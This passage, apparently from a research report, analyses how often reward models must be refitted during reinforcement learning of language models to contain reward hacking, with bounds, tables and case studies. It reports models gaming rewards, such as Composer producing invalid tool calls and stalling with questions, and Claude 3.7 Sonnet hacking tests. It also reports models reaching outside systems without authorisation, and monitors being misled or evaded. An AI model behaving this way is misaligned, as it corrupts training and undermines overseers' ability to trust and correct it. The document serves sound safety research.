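Halving the refit interval T almost halves the largest shift when T is well below w, but barely reduces it when T is above w. A developer who shortens T from 2w to w still faces a possible rise of 80 points.

A width w of 20 steps is close to the estimates for the planted words. To keep the shift under 10 points, the refit interval T has to be below 0.091w, or 1.8 steps. Developers would need to refit about every 2 steps, which allows a shift of 11 points, or every step to guarantee staying under 10. The earlier estimate of 8 points per 2 steps assumed that prevalence rises in a straight line, but the logistic curve is about 37% steeper than that line at its midpoint.

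The same 10-point limit requires a refit every 4 steps for the word bias on HealthBench, whose width is about 44 steps, and about every 100 steps for the slow format bias. At the 6,000-step interval in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, only exploits wider than about 66,000 steps would stay under the limit.

These figures depend somewhat on the shape of the curve. If the log-odds grow in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), which fitted the planted words better, the largest rise between refits is 4x/√(9 + 16x²), where x = T/w. The rise is then 13 points when T = w/10 and 55 points when T = w/2. Keeping it under 10 points for an exploit with a width of 20 steps would require a refit every 1.5 steps.

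### A limit that needs no growth model

Developers can estimate the KL divergence between the policy at the last refit and the current policy, though they can't measure the width of an exploit that has not appeared yet. The KL divergence is the average, over one policy's outputs, of the log ratio of the probabilities the two policies give each output.

By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between two policies is at most √(KL/2). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. The outputs that use an exploit form one such set, so the exploit's prevalence can't change by more than √(KL/2). The same limit applies to every behaviour, including exploits that nobody has identified.

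To guarantee a shift of no more than 10 points, the KL must therefore be at most 0.02 nats. The inequality is almost exact near 50% prevalence, where a rise from 45% to 55% needs at least 0.0201 nats. For rare behaviours, it overstates the possible shift. At a KL of 0.1 nats it gives a limit of 22 points, but by direct calculation an exploit at 1% could reach only about 13%, if the KL is averaged over the earlier policy's outputs. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives refined versions of the inequality for such cases.

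The KL has to be measured over the whole refit interval. If each update has a KL of d, prevalence changes by at most √(d/2) per update and T√(d/2) over T updates. With d = 0.0002, the limit is one percentage point per update, or 10 points over 10 updates. The KL grows faster than this because, for small movements, it is roughly proportional to the square of the distance. Ten equal updates in the same direction therefore produce about 100 times the KL of one.

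A small KL divergence at each update is weak evidence that the policy is still close to where it was at the last refit. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason with blends of tokens, describes runs that collapsed under certain sampling settings. In these runs, the KL between the policies before and after an update stayed below 0.00001 while the divergence from the original model rose.

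### Why long outputs weaken the limit

Training software usually reports KL per token, but Pinsker's inequality uses the KL of the whole output. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects the two with the chain rule for KL, under which the KL of the whole output is the sum of the expected KLs at each token. The same KL per token can therefore add up to a much larger total over a long coding session than over a short answer.

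| Output length (tokens) | Total KL at 0.0001 nats per token | Largest change in prevalence | KL per token needed for a 10-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 22 points | 0.00002 |
| 4,096 | 0.41 | 45 points | 0.000005 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 71 points | 0.000002 |
| 100,000 | 10 | no useful limit | 0.0000002 |

Pinsker's bound, √(KL/2), is 2.24 in the last row, although prevalence cannot change by more than 1. *On f-Divergences* (2018) shows that the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality is tighter than Pinsker's above about 1.59 nats. At 10 nats, it still allows a change of 99.998 percentage points.

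An exploit can become dominant with very little KL, so a better inequality can't solve this problem. A rise from 10% to 90% prevalence needs only 1.76 nats if nothing else about the outputs changes. Over 100,000 tokens, that averages less than 0.00002 nats per token. A coding agent might decide at a single token whether to rewrite the tests or solve the task. Nearly all the KL could be at that token, and the per-token average over the session would barely change.

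Large differences at single tokens occur in practice, although the documented cases have another cause. *LongCat-Next* (2026) attributes many collapses in reinforcement learning to numerical mismatches between the software that generates outputs and the software that trains the model. A token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generation software and 0.01 in the training software, while the other tokens in the same output differed by about 0.001 on average. Averaging hid these tokens, so the developers applied their filter's threshold to each token's difference.

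Averaging over tasks can also hide a large change on a few of them. Li and colleagues prove that limiting the average KL, however tightly, does not limit the largest KL in any one context. Suppose the KL is 1 nat on 1% of tasks and zero on the rest. The average is 0.01 nats, so overall prevalence can change by at most 7 percentage points, but prevalence on the affected tasks could change by up to 71. A developer who wants a limit for each kind of task has to measure the KL for each kind separately.

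Long outputs also undermine the standard guarantee that a small update improves the expected reward. For outputs of 4,096 tokens, a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token and rewards between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues calculate that the classical bound on the error in the predicted improvement is 1,677. If the total KL divergence is only 0.01 nats, their own bounds reduce this to 8.2, or to 4.1 with more information about the two policies. Both values still exceed the maximum reward of 1.

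### How far KL penalties restrain the policy

An older algorithm, trust region policy optimization, explicitly limits how far each update can move the policy. Its calculations take too much computation for large language models, so developers mostly use KL penalties and clipped updates instead.

A KL penalty subtracts β × KL from the reward, where β is a fixed weight and KL is the divergence of the current policy from a reference policy. The penalty discourages movement away from the reference policy but doesn't cap it. At the optimum, an exploit's log-odds exceed their reference value by its reward advantage divided by β. Suppose the advantage is 0.5 and the exploit appears in 1% of the reference policy's outputs. Its share would rise to 1.6% with β = 1 and to 60% with β = 0.1.

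The penalty's reference model is also usually the wrong one for limiting how far the policy shifts between refits. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) used the initial model as the reference in all its training experiments. Such a penalty depends on the policy's distance from the initial model, not on how far it has moved since the last refit. The policy could therefore replace one behaviour with another at little extra penalty if both are equally far from the initial model. Developers could instead reset the reference to the current policy at every refit, so that the penalty opposes movement since then.

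Common implementations don't always apply the intended KL penalty. Developers estimate the KL from samples and can put the estimate in the reward or in the training loss. Shah and colleagues compared both placements for two estimators. The simpler one, the log of the probability ratio, gives the correct gradient when placed in the reward. In the loss, its gradient is zero on average, so it provides no systematic restraint, and some of these runs became unstable. A lower-variance estimator gave a biased gradient in either position. Training collapsed when this estimator was in the reward but was stable when it was in the loss, where GRPO implementations often put it.

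Even so, a penalty can be important for keeping training stable. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, reports that removing the KL penalty caused catastrophic failure, while all training metrics remained stable with the penalty in place.

### How far clipping restrains the policy

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and standard versions of GRPO use clipping. For each sampled token, they compute the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. Once this ratio has moved outside a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the reward favours, the token stops contributing to the update.

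The clipping range is set relative to the policy that generated the current batch, so it moves with the policy. If each of ten batches raises a token's probability by 20%, the probability ends up 6.2 times as high. Clipping can slow the policy's movement, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move between two refits.

PPO's clipping doesn't strictly keep probability ratios within the set range, even within a batch. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) measured ratios above 4 on almost all their benchmark tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. Clipping removes one sample's contribution to the update, but other samples still change the shared parameters, which can push that sample's ratio further out of range. The conditions for this held for 25% to 45% of samples, depending on the task. They also proved that the KL divergence between the old and new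 policies can be arbitrarily large even when the sampled action's ratio stays within the range, because the probabilities of the other actions can change freely.

The ratio is a particularly poor measure of movement in language models because their vocabularies are large. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, so a limit of 0.8 permits the change. If the token begins an honest solution and the only alternative begins an exploit, the exploit's probability has risen from 1% to 20% in one update. If the policy had sampled the exploit instead, the ratio would have been 20 and clipping would have applied. Clipping therefore restrains this movement only if the policy samples the exploit.

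*You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) points out that total variation would be limited if every ratio did stay in range. For ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, the limit is 0.1 per token. These limits can add up over a sequence, so ten tokens are enough to reach the maximum total variation of 1.

Newer methods control movement more directly. Once the estimated divergence of a token's distribution exceeds a limit, Qi and colleagues block updates that would increase it. One version uses the absolute change in the sampled token's probability, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 counts as 0.19. However, if a token is already beyond the limit, nothing moves it back towards the limit. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a smooth penalty that weakens the update as the token approaches the limit and reverses it beyond that point. This made training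 more stable, but the penalty still applies to each token separately and is relative to the policy that generated the data.

Other methods discard whole outputs. Li and colleagues rejected an output if the KL at any token was too large, and found that this kept training stable where PPO clipping made the instability worse. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead averages an estimate of the KL over each output, and its experiments use thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 nats per token. Over 10,000 tokens, that is 10 to 100 nats, far too much for Pinsker's inequality to limit prevalence. These filters protect the policy from unreliable data, but they don't move it back towards an earlier policy.

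### A jump in the best response, with a slow policy

A policy needs time to reach its best response, even when that best response jumps. In the threshold example from Perdomo and colleagues, the best response is a prevalence of 1 when the penalty is below 1/2 and 0 when it is above.

Suppose the policy covers only a fraction a of the distance to its best response between refits. *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments* (Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues, 2022) analyses this kind of gradual response, using examples such as drivers who adjust slowly to new parking prices. If a fraction λ of the old behaviour remains after each step, λⁿ remains after n steps, so a refit interval of n steps gives a = 1 − λⁿ.

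Over one interval, prevalence shifts by a times its distance from the best response. Prevalence lies between 0 and 1, so this distance is at most 1 and the shift is at most a. This bound holds even if the best response is discontinuous. With λ = 0.9, prevalence can shift by up to 65 percentage points over an interval of 10 steps and up to 10 over an interval of 1 step.

Now let each refit set the penalty equal to the latest prevalence. With a = 0.1 and no exploits at first, prevalence goes to 10%, 19%, 27%, 34%, 41%, 47% and 52%. The last value pushes the penalty above the threshold, so prevalence falls to 47%, then rises to 52% again. In the long run, it alternates between

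(1 − a)/(2 − a) and 1/(2 − a).

The difference between these values is a/(2 − a), or about a/2 when a is small.

Shorter intervals thus restore a bounded shift per refit, but the loop still doesn't converge exactly. The policy moves towards 1 under a penalty of 0.499 and towards 0 under a penalty of 0.501, so from the same starting point, the resulting prevalences differ by *a* after one interval. A shorter interval makes this jump smaller but can't remove it, so the sensitivity is still infinite and the retraining theorem doesn't apply.

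Exact convergence can return if the policy also slows down near the threshold. In the logistic model, k is proportional to the exploit's reward advantage. If this advantage is 1/2 minus the penalty, growth slows to zero as the penalty approaches 1/2. The loop then settles at exactly 50% prevalence if T is below about 0.91w, where w is the width with no penalty. GRPO's reward scaling can remove this slowdown, because a tiny advantage produces the same update as a large one if nothing else makes the reward vary.

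How far the policy can shift also depends on how it slows. At T = w/10, a policy that closes a constant fraction of the gap at each step can shift by up to 20 points, compared with 11 for logistic growth.

### Conditions for a bounded shift to help

The T/w formula assumes that training changes behaviour continuously and at the speed measured earlier. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their subnetworks, could violate the assumption of continuity. Li and colleagues explain that a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process a token, and can cut the token's probability from 0.9 to about 0.001. An exploit that depended on such a switch could spread with almost no warning in earlier steps.

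Bounded shifts help only if the refit removes the exploit's reward advantage. A refit that halves the advantage halves k and doubles w, but the exploit keeps spreading. Developers could see only small changes at each refit while the exploit gradually took over. If the refit reduces the advantage to exactly zero, the logistic model predicts that prevalence stays where it is. Prevalence falls only if the new proxy scores the exploit below honest work.

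The formula also assumes no delay between sampling the policy's outputs and training on the corrected proxy. Suppose the delay is d steps and training continues during it. An exploit that is just too rare to notice in one set of samples will appear in the next set, T steps later, and the correction will take effect d steps after that. The largest rise before the correction is then tanh(ln 3 × (T + d)/w).

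Delays of several steps are normal in asynchronous training, where the policy keeps learning while other machines generate outputs. Hu and colleagues trained a small model stably for 6,000 updates on outputs from policies about four updates old, and a larger one for 1,450 updates on outputs about eight updates old. Outputs that are recent enough to train the policy may still be too old for a refit, because the prevalence of an exploit with a width of 20 steps can rise by 41 percentage points in eight steps.

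With a width of 20 steps and a delay of 8 steps, refitting every 2 steps allows a rise of 50 points instead of 11. Refitting at every step reduces the rise only to 46 points. Halving the delay to 4 steps, while still refitting every 2 steps, reduces it to 32.

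## What frequent refitting costs and when to refit on a signal

Shorter refit intervals limit how far an exploit can spread between refits, but they also leave less time to judge outputs for each refit. A refit can correct only what its sample contains, because without examples of an exploit, the training data contains no evidence that the exploit should score lower. If an exploit appears in 1% of outputs, a random sample of 100 misses it 37% of the time, and a sample of 20 misses it 82% of the time.

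### A fixed labelling budget

Suppose people can label 10 outputs per training step, so a refit every T steps can use 10T fresh labels, all for outputs of the current policy. The reward model trains only on these labels and needs five examples of an exploit to learn to penalise it. The exploit's log-odds rise by k = 0.227 per step, the average rate for the words "midnight" and "forgotten" in Prime Intellect's experiments.

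1. A sample of 10T outputs contains five exploits on average when prevalence is 0.5/T. That is 2.5% for T = 20 but 25% for T = 2.
2. In the worst case, prevalence is just below this level at one refit, which therefore misses the exploit.
3. The exploit then spreads for another T steps, adding 0.227T to its log-odds, before the next refit corrects it.

The fourth column of the table gives the result. The last two columns change one assumption each.

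| Refit interval T | Labels per refit | Prevalence needed for five examples | Worst case, fresh labels only | Worst case, keeping old labels | Worst case, fivefold screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 2.5% | 71% | 70% | 32% |
| 10 | 100 | 5% | 34% | 31% | 9% |
| 5 | 50 | 10% | 26% | 18% | 6% |
| 2 | 20 | 25% | 34% | 13% | 8% |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 56% | 12% | 12% |

With fresh labels only, refitting every 2 steps is no better than refitting every 10, and refitting at every step is worse than either. Let c be the number of examples needed divided by the number of labels per step; c is 0.5 here. The worst-case log-odds are then ln(c/(T − c)) + kT. The interval that minimizes them is T = c + 1/k, which is 4.9 steps, or about a quarter of this exploit's transition width. Doubling the budget to 20 labels per step barely changes the best interval but lowers the worst case from 26% to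 14%. For an exploit that spreads ten times more slowly, the best interval with the original budget is about 45 steps, and the worst case is 3%.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. Five is the average number of examples drawn at the threshold, and there is roughly a 40% chance of drawing fewer, which would delay the correction by another interval. A real reward model also has no sharp limit at five examples.

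Keeping old labels removes the penalty for refitting often, because examples accumulate across refits. An output that exploited the proxy 20 steps ago is still a valid example of the exploit. But old examples help less if the exploit changes form, as the rewritten tests did in *From Rebound to Remedy*. A few exploits in a large pool may also have little influence on the reward model unless developers give them extra weight.

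The last column assumes that people use only fresh labels but use a filter to choose which outputs to label, making exploits five times as common as in a random sample. Screening can concentrate exploits much more than this when developers know what to look for. After models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had its model Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. Incidents that passed the first scan were therefore about 50 times as common in the transcripts Claude reviewed as in the full set.

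However, an earlier, narrower search missed the transcripts that contained one of the four incidents. In a refit loop, an exploit that the filter overlooks would get few or no labels, so some labels should still go to randomly chosen outputs.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Production loops have much larger budgets than this example. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the code-editor company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It deploys the new checkpoint if it passes a set of tests. A cycle takes about five hours.

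Because the cycle is short, the training data come from the model being updated or a nearly identical one. But the rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch, which Cursor can collect only because it has so many users. In a comparison run on real users, the method increased the share of edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

Composer's checkpoints are at least five hours apart. This interval is different from the refit interval T, because new user reactions arrive in every cycle but the rules that turn them into rewards stay the same until engineers change them. Composer learned to exploit these rules in at least two ways.

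The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so let it avoid a negative reward. More frequent training on the remaining data couldn't have corrected this, because that data contained no examples of the exploit. Cursor fixed it by including invalid tool calls as negative examples.

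The second was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, so the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

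Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make hacks harder to get away with than simulated tasks do, and that each attempted hack serves as a bug report. This is plausible for failures that annoy users, but users see only the deployed product. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes later exploits on artificial training tasks, where the model had to restore a feature removed from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. Cursor found these exploits with automated monitoring agents instead of user feedback.

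### Anthropic's review backlog

A sample can miss an exploit, as happened with Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack test cases. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, user testing missed this behaviour because it was rare in normal use and appeared mostly after repeated attempts at certain coding tasks. Automated classifiers found it in training transcripts, but only late in training, and Anthropic could make only partial corrections before release.

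Anthropic then expanded its monitoring from a handful of classifiers to an automated review of every training environment, before and during each run. But the system relied on people to judge each flag, and by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than the system could vet them.

Shortening the interval between automated checks doesn't help once the checks raise flags faster than people can resolve them. If the checks flag 100 environments a week and people can resolve 80, then after ten weeks there is a backlog of 200 flags, and a new one waits two and a half weeks for a decision. During that time, a policy could train on the flawed environment for far longer than it takes for an exploit to become dominant.

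In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software and the review process while the environments' owners tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and pass the new review before it could enter another training run.

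The freeze gave reviewers time to catch up, but it meant a month without new environments, and some flawed environments still got past the automated checks. An earlier fix, returning to a checkpoint from three days before, had dealt with two unwanted behaviours in a single run but could not reduce the flow of new problems.

### Refitting when a signal appears

Developers could save reviewers' time by refitting only when a signal suggests that something is wrong. This is common for ordinary prediction models, which become less accurate as the world changes. Yet *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) points out that developers who retrain whenever the data shift don't account for the cost of retraining. The best schedule depends on that cost, the cost of mistakes and how well the models will perform in future.

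*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining a classifier on a fixed schedule with two kinds of trigger. One trigger retrained it when its recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other when ADWIN, a statistical test, detected a change in the error rate. Each method had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings. The table shows average accuracy after the data changed in the synthetic tests.

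| Change in the data | Fixed schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% |

The fixed schedule did better than the triggers on abrupt and gradual changes. The threshold trigger used between 66% and 77% of its budget before the change, in response to noise, while ADWIN often failed to detect gradual changes. The triggers' small advantage on recurring changes was not statistically reliable.

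Delays also reduced the number of retrainings, because in the simulation a new retraining could not start until the previous one was in use. With a delay of 520 steps and a schedule of every 500, the system skipped every second retraining in its budget. Developers who shorten T below the time a refit takes would face the same problem unless they can work on several refits at once.

Dasari's tests used simple linear classifiers, whose data changed for reasons unrelated to their training. An exploit spreads because training rewards it, so a missed signal could do more harm than it did in those tests. When the classifiers also learned from each new example between retrainings, the choice of schedule made no practical difference. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well triggers would work for a reward model, but they show how quickly false alarms can use up a small budget.

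### Probes that give early warning

A better trigger would fire before an exploit becomes common. The variance of the hidden reward peaks too late, when the exploit is already in about half of all outputs. The CHERRL detection agent of Wang and colleagues accurately identifies when hacking began, but it works from complete training logs.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested whether a model's ability to recognise exploits could provide an earlier signal. In their main experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model, on programming problems. The proxy was an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes: an object that counts as equal to anything, an early exit from the program, and a change to the test configuration. They used a complete test suite, held out from training, to check whether programs worked.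 A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the proxy but less than 10% on the complete suite.

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of problems and proposed solutions, without any test results. They asked three questions about each solution:

1. Does it correctly solve the task?
2. Would a limited test suite accept it?
3. Is there a specific way it could pass the tests without solving the task?

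Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The overall probe score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers scored at least 4. It measures whether the model can recognise that a solution is wrong, predict that the tests will accept it and explain why. Because the solutions stay the same, a rise in the score reflects a change in the model rather than in the programs it writes.

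The three abilities emerged in order, with scores passing a threshold of 0.25 at about step 27 for judging correctness, step 47 for predicting the tests and step 103 for explaining the exploit. Sustained hacking, defined as a prevalence of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164, 40 steps after the overall probe score passed 0.35. Beigi and colleagues call this threshold descriptive, although nearby thresholds gave the same order.

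The probe score and the prevalence of hacking both rise during training, so the score might add no information beyond current prevalence. To check this, Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset by both measures and recorded the prevalence 20 steps later.

| Current prevalence | Low probe score | Medium probe score | High probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
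| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints with a high probe score and almost no hacking later hacked more than checkpoints with a low score that were already hacking in 15% to 30% of outputs. This is good evidence that the score adds information beyond the current hacking rate in this setting.

The model's written reasoning was less informative, with no explanation of the exploit in about a third of the cases where the probes elicited one. Signals in the model's activations appeared earliest, 4 to 7 steps before the corresponding probe answers. Removing these signals lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points but increased ordinary failures. Coding accuracy without an evaluator barely fell.

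Across checkpoints, the probe score also explained 77% of the variation in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, and it rose about 45 steps before they did. This is a correlation within training, so it doesn't show that the ability to recognise exploits causes wider misbehaviour.

The main practical limitation is that the probes use known hacks. Developers who already have examples of these hacks could add them to the next refit without waiting for a warning. The activation signals are also hard to use in a first run, because the researchers identified them from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had begun. But the signals still worked on types of exploit that the researchers had left out when identifying them, so developers might be able to reuse them to watch for new exploits.

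### What happened when the evaluator changed

At about step 180, when 40% of outputs were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. This amounts to testing several refits of the same proxy.

The researchers closed two of the three loopholes in three copies. Hacking moved to the remaining loophole, which accounted for 85% to 91% of hacks in each copy. After 60 steps, 49% to 61% of outputs used it, depending on the loophole. Probe answers about that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before the behaviour increased, a shorter warning than the original 40 steps.

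Another copy trained on the complete test suite. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the overall probe score stayed at about 0.73. When the researchers restored the flawed proxy after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The correction had reduced the hacking without removing the ability behind it. Only random rewards brought the probe score back down to about 0.15, and they provided no useful training.

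This makes the overall score a poor trigger for refitting after the first correction. With a threshold of 0.35, the alarm would have sounded at every check while the copy trained on the complete suite was behaving well. It would have correctly indicated how quickly hacking could return, but it would not have helped developers decide when to refit. They would need to watch for changes in the scores for individual exploits, and would have less time to respond.

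### False alarms

Even an accurate signal can produce mostly false alarms when real exploits are rare. Suppose developers check every 5 steps for 1,000 steps, and each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm. They can expect four false alarms. If the run has one real exploit and the signal catches it, only one alarm in five is real.

Waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 0.08 if the errors are independent. But it would delay the response by 5 steps, during which an exploit with k = 0.227 grows from 5% to 14% prevalence. A compromise is to run a targeted search for examples after the first alarm and refit only if the search finds them. The search also helps because a warning at low prevalence doesn't provide enough examples for a correction.

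Thresholds may need recalibrating for each model. In Beigi and colleagues' training, Llama 3 8B Instruct ended with a higher probe score than the 14B Qwen model (0.82 versus 0.78) but a lower hack rate (48% versus 65%). Dasari found a similar problem in a simpler setting, where the same threshold used up the entire budget before the change in some random versions of the data and after it in another.

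False alarms can also make people ignore real ones. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correctly flagged environments as false positives, which left the flawed environments in training for longer. It has since been tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Adding "canaries", which are easily hackable problems, to an evaluation set should give a clearer signal by revealing hacking early. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes testing how well they work. Another option is to use classifiers to monitor the model's activations while it writes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of hacking often appear in the activations before they appear in the final output. However, this gives warning within a single answer rather than many training steps ahead, and the classifiers may become less reliable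 as the policy changes.

### Training against the signal

A signal can stop working if training rewards the policy for avoiding it. Deng and colleagues warn that adding a hack monitor to the reward may teach models to disguise their hacks. When Anthropic built a classifier to detect attempts to escape from training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding evasion. It also added safeguards after finding that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

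Using a signal only to decide when to refit puts less pressure on the policy, because the signal's score never enters the reward. Some pressure remains, though, if the refits remove only the exploits that the signal detects. Suppose that 1% of exploits take a form the signal misses, and that each refit removes nine-tenths of the others. The total number of exploits would fall sharply, but the hidden form would make up 9% of those remaining after one refit, 50% after two and 91% after three.

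A monitor can also fail when no model has been trained against it. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads models' reasoning, on the transcripts of its security incidents. It would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which misled the monitor too. Developers can check for such failures by judging a random sample of outputs, whether or not there has been an alarm. They can also keep a second monitor that has no influence on refits or rewards, but it stops being independent once they start correcting the exploits it finds.

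## What refitting achieves in experiments and after a late correction

In early experiments on training agents from human preferences, agents learned unintended behavior when researchers did not keep refitting the reward model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, normally gathered new comparisons throughout training. When they gathered them all at the start instead, the reward predictor captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also reported agents that exploited reward models after the researchers stopped updating them.

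### Four rounds of refitting

Wolf and colleagues ran the most systematic test of the loop on language models. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human judges and also supplied the reference reward, which stood for what people really want. There were four rounds of 6,000 policy steps each, and most configurations had eight random seeds. The researchers varied three choices:

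- *Data:* each new reward model trained on the newest comparisons, on all comparisons so far, or on a fixed-size sample from every round.
- *Reward:* the policy trained against the newest reward model, the average or lowest score of all the reward models so far, or one model with their averaged parameters.
- *Starting policy:* each round began from the original policy, from the previous round's final policy, or from a point between the previous round's start and finish.

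With pooled data and a restart from the original policy each round, the gap between proxy and reference reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the reference reward fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original, but by the fourth it stayed positive at those distances. Gains diminished after three rounds for most methods, and every configuration still showed some overoptimization after four.

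Pooling all the comparisons worked best. The amount of data is a likelier explanation than the damping of oscillations that fitting to all past data can produce in theory. The pooled set was four times as large by the last round, and the fixed-size sample, which also drew on every round, did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. When the reward models were small, combining them gave no clear advantage over using the newest one. With larger reward models, using their average or lowest score worked nearly as well as pooling.

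Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and reference scores. In every round, the two distributions grew apart again once the policy had moved well beyond the outputs in the reward model's training data. This suggests that 6,000 steps was too long to train against one proxy, but they did not vary the refit interval.

### Experiments that change the refit schedule

*Cooper* (2025) compares training a policy on maths problems against a frozen reward model with training it against one that is updated continually alongside the policy. With the frozen model, accuracy on a standard test fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated model, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at about 58%. The updates therefore prevented the drop in accuracy but did little to raise it beyond what the policy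 had reached with the frozen model before the collapse.

Updating the reward helps less when the policy has little to exploit. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a reward that learns to distinguish the policy's answers from human demonstrations. When the reward could not use answer length, policies scored 84.6% against a standard instruction-tuned model if the reward was updated and 83.2% if it was not. Updating had a clearer benefit when the reward could use length and the policy exploited it.

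Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared three schedules for a 9-billion-parameter model, with a larger model simulating people's choices. They fitted the reward model once, refitted it every 400 batches of 64 choices, or updated it after every batch. With the same number of choices, both schedules with repeated updates did much better than the single fit. Asghari and colleagues say the improvement grows as the interval shrinks, but 400 batches was the only intermediate interval they tested.

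The two schedules also differed in other ways. The 400-batch version restarted the policy and the reward model at every refit, while the version with constant updates kept training both. It also selected its training pairs differently and added a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. Earlier online methods without this constant improved at first and then deteriorated sharply, so updating the reward model after every batch was not enough to keep training stable.

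Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories. A stronger model stood in for a human expert, and the proxy learned to reproduce its written evaluations. With a refit every 800 steps and 10,000 new evaluations each time, the policy improved as much as it did when trained directly on the expert's scores. With a refit every 500 steps and only 4,500 or 1,500 new evaluations each time, it achieved about 80% of that improvement. Ye and Benton describe the training as generally robust to reasonable interval sizes, although the amount of data differed between these schedules as well as the interval.

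A proxy that learned only the expert's numerical scores was much less robust. After each refit, it agreed with the expert again, but the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps. A refit interval of several hundred steps was therefore acceptable for one proxy and too long for another, even with the same task and a similar amount of data.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and compared intervals of 10,000 to 100,000 training samples between refits of the reward model. Longer intervals gave a higher final reference score, and the 10,000-sample interval did significantly worse than the others. Shorter intervals had an advantage only early in training.

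This result gives little evidence about whether refitting can catch a new exploit, because the refits used no new labels. Ackermann and colleagues instead gave more weight to the original comparisons whose answers the current policy was more likely to write. If those comparisons contained no examples of an exploit, the refitted reward model had none to learn from, however soon the refit came.

Each refit also reset the value function, a network that predicts the policy's reward so that PPO can measure whether an output did better than expected. The value function was still inaccurate during the first 20,000 samples after a reset, so a 10,000-sample interval ended before it had recovered. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this may explain the poor result. GRPO would avoid this problem because it has no value function, but computing time would still be an obstacle. A refit took about 52 minutes,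 while 100,000 samples of policy training took 169 minutes. At an interval of 10,000 samples, refitting would take about three times as long as the training between refits.

### Corrections every five steps

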